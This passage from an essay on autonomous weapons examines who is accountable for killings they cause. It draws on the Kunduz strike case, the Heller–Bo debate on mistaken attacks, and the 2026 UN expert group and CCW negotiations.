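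States don't have to fully investigate every death in battle. The Minnesota Protocol (2016), a set of United Nations guidelines, recommends an assessment after any attack that appears to have caused casualties, and requires a full investigation if there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime. A routine assessment might be enough for attack A, while B and C would need more.

An investigation can attribute a killing to a person even if no one is convicted. In 2009, near Kunduz in Afghanistan, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. American aircraft dropped the bombs, and many of the dead were civilians. German prosecutors established that Klein had ordered the strike, but closed the case because they found he had believed that only insurgents were there. Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons in the strike, complained to the European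 Court of Human Rights that the investigation had been inadequate, and in 2021 the court ruled against him.

This is close to what Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know, though Hanan evidently didn't think it was enough. Some relatives may not get even this much. The United States, for example, has long denied that its main human rights treaty obligations apply to its conduct abroad.

Opaque software in autonomous weapons can make it difficult to work out what happened, but digital logs might help investigators trace it back to particular people (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*). In attack B, a log could show that the weapon misidentified the farmer's irrigation pipe as a gun. Nobody had a reason for killing him in particular, so the log couldn't give one, but investigators could tell his family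 that the commander had knowingly accepted the risk of such errors, and why.

### Heller and Bo on mistaken attacks

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics exaggerate the accountability gap. Soldiers do not commit a war crime if they attack a civilian vehicle they genuinely believe is an enemy tank, or if their normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks similar accidents with autonomous weapons are a concern only if they leave a larger gap than already exists. He expects these weapons to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, partly because they lack negative emotions.

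Marta Bo's 2025 reply, *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She blames the gap partly on laws that mainly criminalise intended harm, and on governments that lack the will to deal with unintended harm. She also cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless. The officer who estimated the casualties may think the commander forced him to give an unrealistic figure, while the commander may think he acted on good information. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide what was wrong with the whole process.

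Bo also doubts that we can compare human errors with machine errors so neatly. Armies increasingly use people and software together, and one error can lead to another, as when earlier faults in the system make a person's error inevitable. There are no good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so it is hard to say whether a weapon does better. Bo expects courts to focus less on intent and more on whether people ignored foreseeable risks or failed to supervise the system.

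Heller's comparison works well for attack B as the patrol case describes it, because a careful gunner could also have mistaken the pipe for a gun. But Bo is right that people may conclude too quickly that nobody was at fault. If investigators found that the makers had never tested the software on farm vehicles, that excuse would look much weaker, at least for the makers.

Their dispute is mostly about accountability. The soldier in Heller's example killed the people in the vehicle, whether or not he committed a crime. Bo comes closer to authorship when she asks who launches an attack if programmers, people who label data and operators all influence it. She cites Gaeta as finding this unclear, but Gaeta raises the question and then answers that the user launches the attack. Bo's doubt is stronger when software recommends targets to a large staff than when one commander releases the weapons.

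### A state instead of a human author

In the patrol case, the attacks are attributable to the state because the commander launched them, so they are also attributable to the commander. But a killing can be attributable to a state without being any person's act. The three officers who each fill in part of a launch form all belong to the army, so the strike is the state's act even if none of them, alone or together, did the killing.

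Pacholska's proposal for more advanced weapons would separate state responsibility from individual responsibility even further. She thinks that under existing law the wrongful act would be the commander's decision to use such a weapon, but that it would be unfair to discipline or prosecute a commander if the weapon passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. She suggests that if states ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation, the law should treat the weapons themselves as agents of the state, though not as moral agents. The state would then be responsible for what a weapon did without anyone having to find a wrongful human act.

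This might be fairer to the commander in attack D, where a weapon with goals of its own kills prisoners. But it would not satisfy the attribution requirement, under which each killing must be attributable to a human.

When a state kills, most of its citizens have no part in the killing, unlike the members of a gun crew. A citizen who voted against the war hasn't killed the crew of the armoured car, and neither has a tax inspector, although both belong to the state. So even if a state is just its people, it doesn't follow that each of them did what the state did.

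Whether it is enough to attribute a killing to a state depends on what the attribution is for. If the purpose is that somebody should owe the relatives compensation, an explanation and an apology, a state can owe all three, and it may still exist long after the commander has died. But a state can't lie awake over the decision or feel the agent-regret that the lorry driver feels. If the purpose is to ensure that a person took the crew's lives seriously before killing them, attributing the attack to a state doesn't help.

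### What diplomats mean by responsibility

Governments have mostly discussed responsibility for autonomous weapons in the UN group of experts. Bo and colleagues report that the group's 2019 guiding principles require humans to retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another principle requires states to ensure accountability under international law, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.

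The principle about human responsibility also refers to accountability, and its reasoning depends on how the two are related. Nobody can transfer accountability to a flood, but it doesn't follow that a human must be responsible for every drowning. The inference works only if we already assume that somebody must be responsible for the use of a weapon. That assumption is reasonable for a *decision* to use one, because every decision is someone's. In the patrol case, the commander's decision to release the weapons satisfies the principle. The attribution requirement is stricter because it applies to each killing that follows.

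The principle seems to apply to lawful attacks too, since it isn't limited to decisions that turn out badly. It therefore doesn't depend on punishment, even though it mentions accountability. Bo and colleagues distinguish two uses of "responsibility" in law, one concerning what people must do in future and the other concerning who must answer for past violations. They found that the experts had mainly discussed the first. The group's 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, refers to "humans responsible for the planning and conducting of attacks", meaning the people whose job is to plan and conduct them.

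The draft the group was negotiating in early 2026 went slightly further than the 2019 principle, because it ruled out transferring either responsibility *or* accountability to machines. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, welcomed this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but argued that neither responsibility nor accountability is meaningfully possible without meaningful human control. That is plausible for blame, but for state responsibility it conflicts with Gaeta's argument, which implies that a state is responsible for its army's attacks even if nobody could control the weapon once it was active.

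### The agreement of September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported two days later that the text was not yet public. But the group's Dutch chair described it the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. They also require that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, and they include measures on responsibility and accountability.

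On this description, "responsibility" still seems to mean mainly complying with the law. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version had dropped a reference to ethical considerations and mentioned only humanitarian law where earlier drafts had covered all international law. The duty to investigate under human rights law still applies, but these changes make the text less useful to relatives who want to rely on it. The final version also left out explainability, which matters if answering the relatives' questions depends on understanding what the software did.

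Governments disagreed even about what they had accepted. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, Türkiye said that the elements created no new legal obligations and that "control and human judgment" did not mean direct control of a weapon throughout its use. On that reading, a commander could exercise the required control by setting limits beforehand, as she does in the patrol case.

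### The November conference and the main camps

In November 2026 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group works, met in Geneva and gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews reported that the experts must recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take, possibly a binding protocol to the convention. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

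One camp wanted to negotiate binding rules immediately. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported, drawing on Reuters, that about 100 countries supported such rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

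The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules. Russia argued in September that existing law applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

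Britain and China took less definite positions in September. Britain wanted a new mandate that could attract broad support, and China said it supported developing rules by consensus within the convention.

The ICRC regretted the outcome. Its *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) had recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature. According to Anews, the ICRC also called on states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and noted that in October 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee had supported a call for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can still block a binding protocol in 2028.
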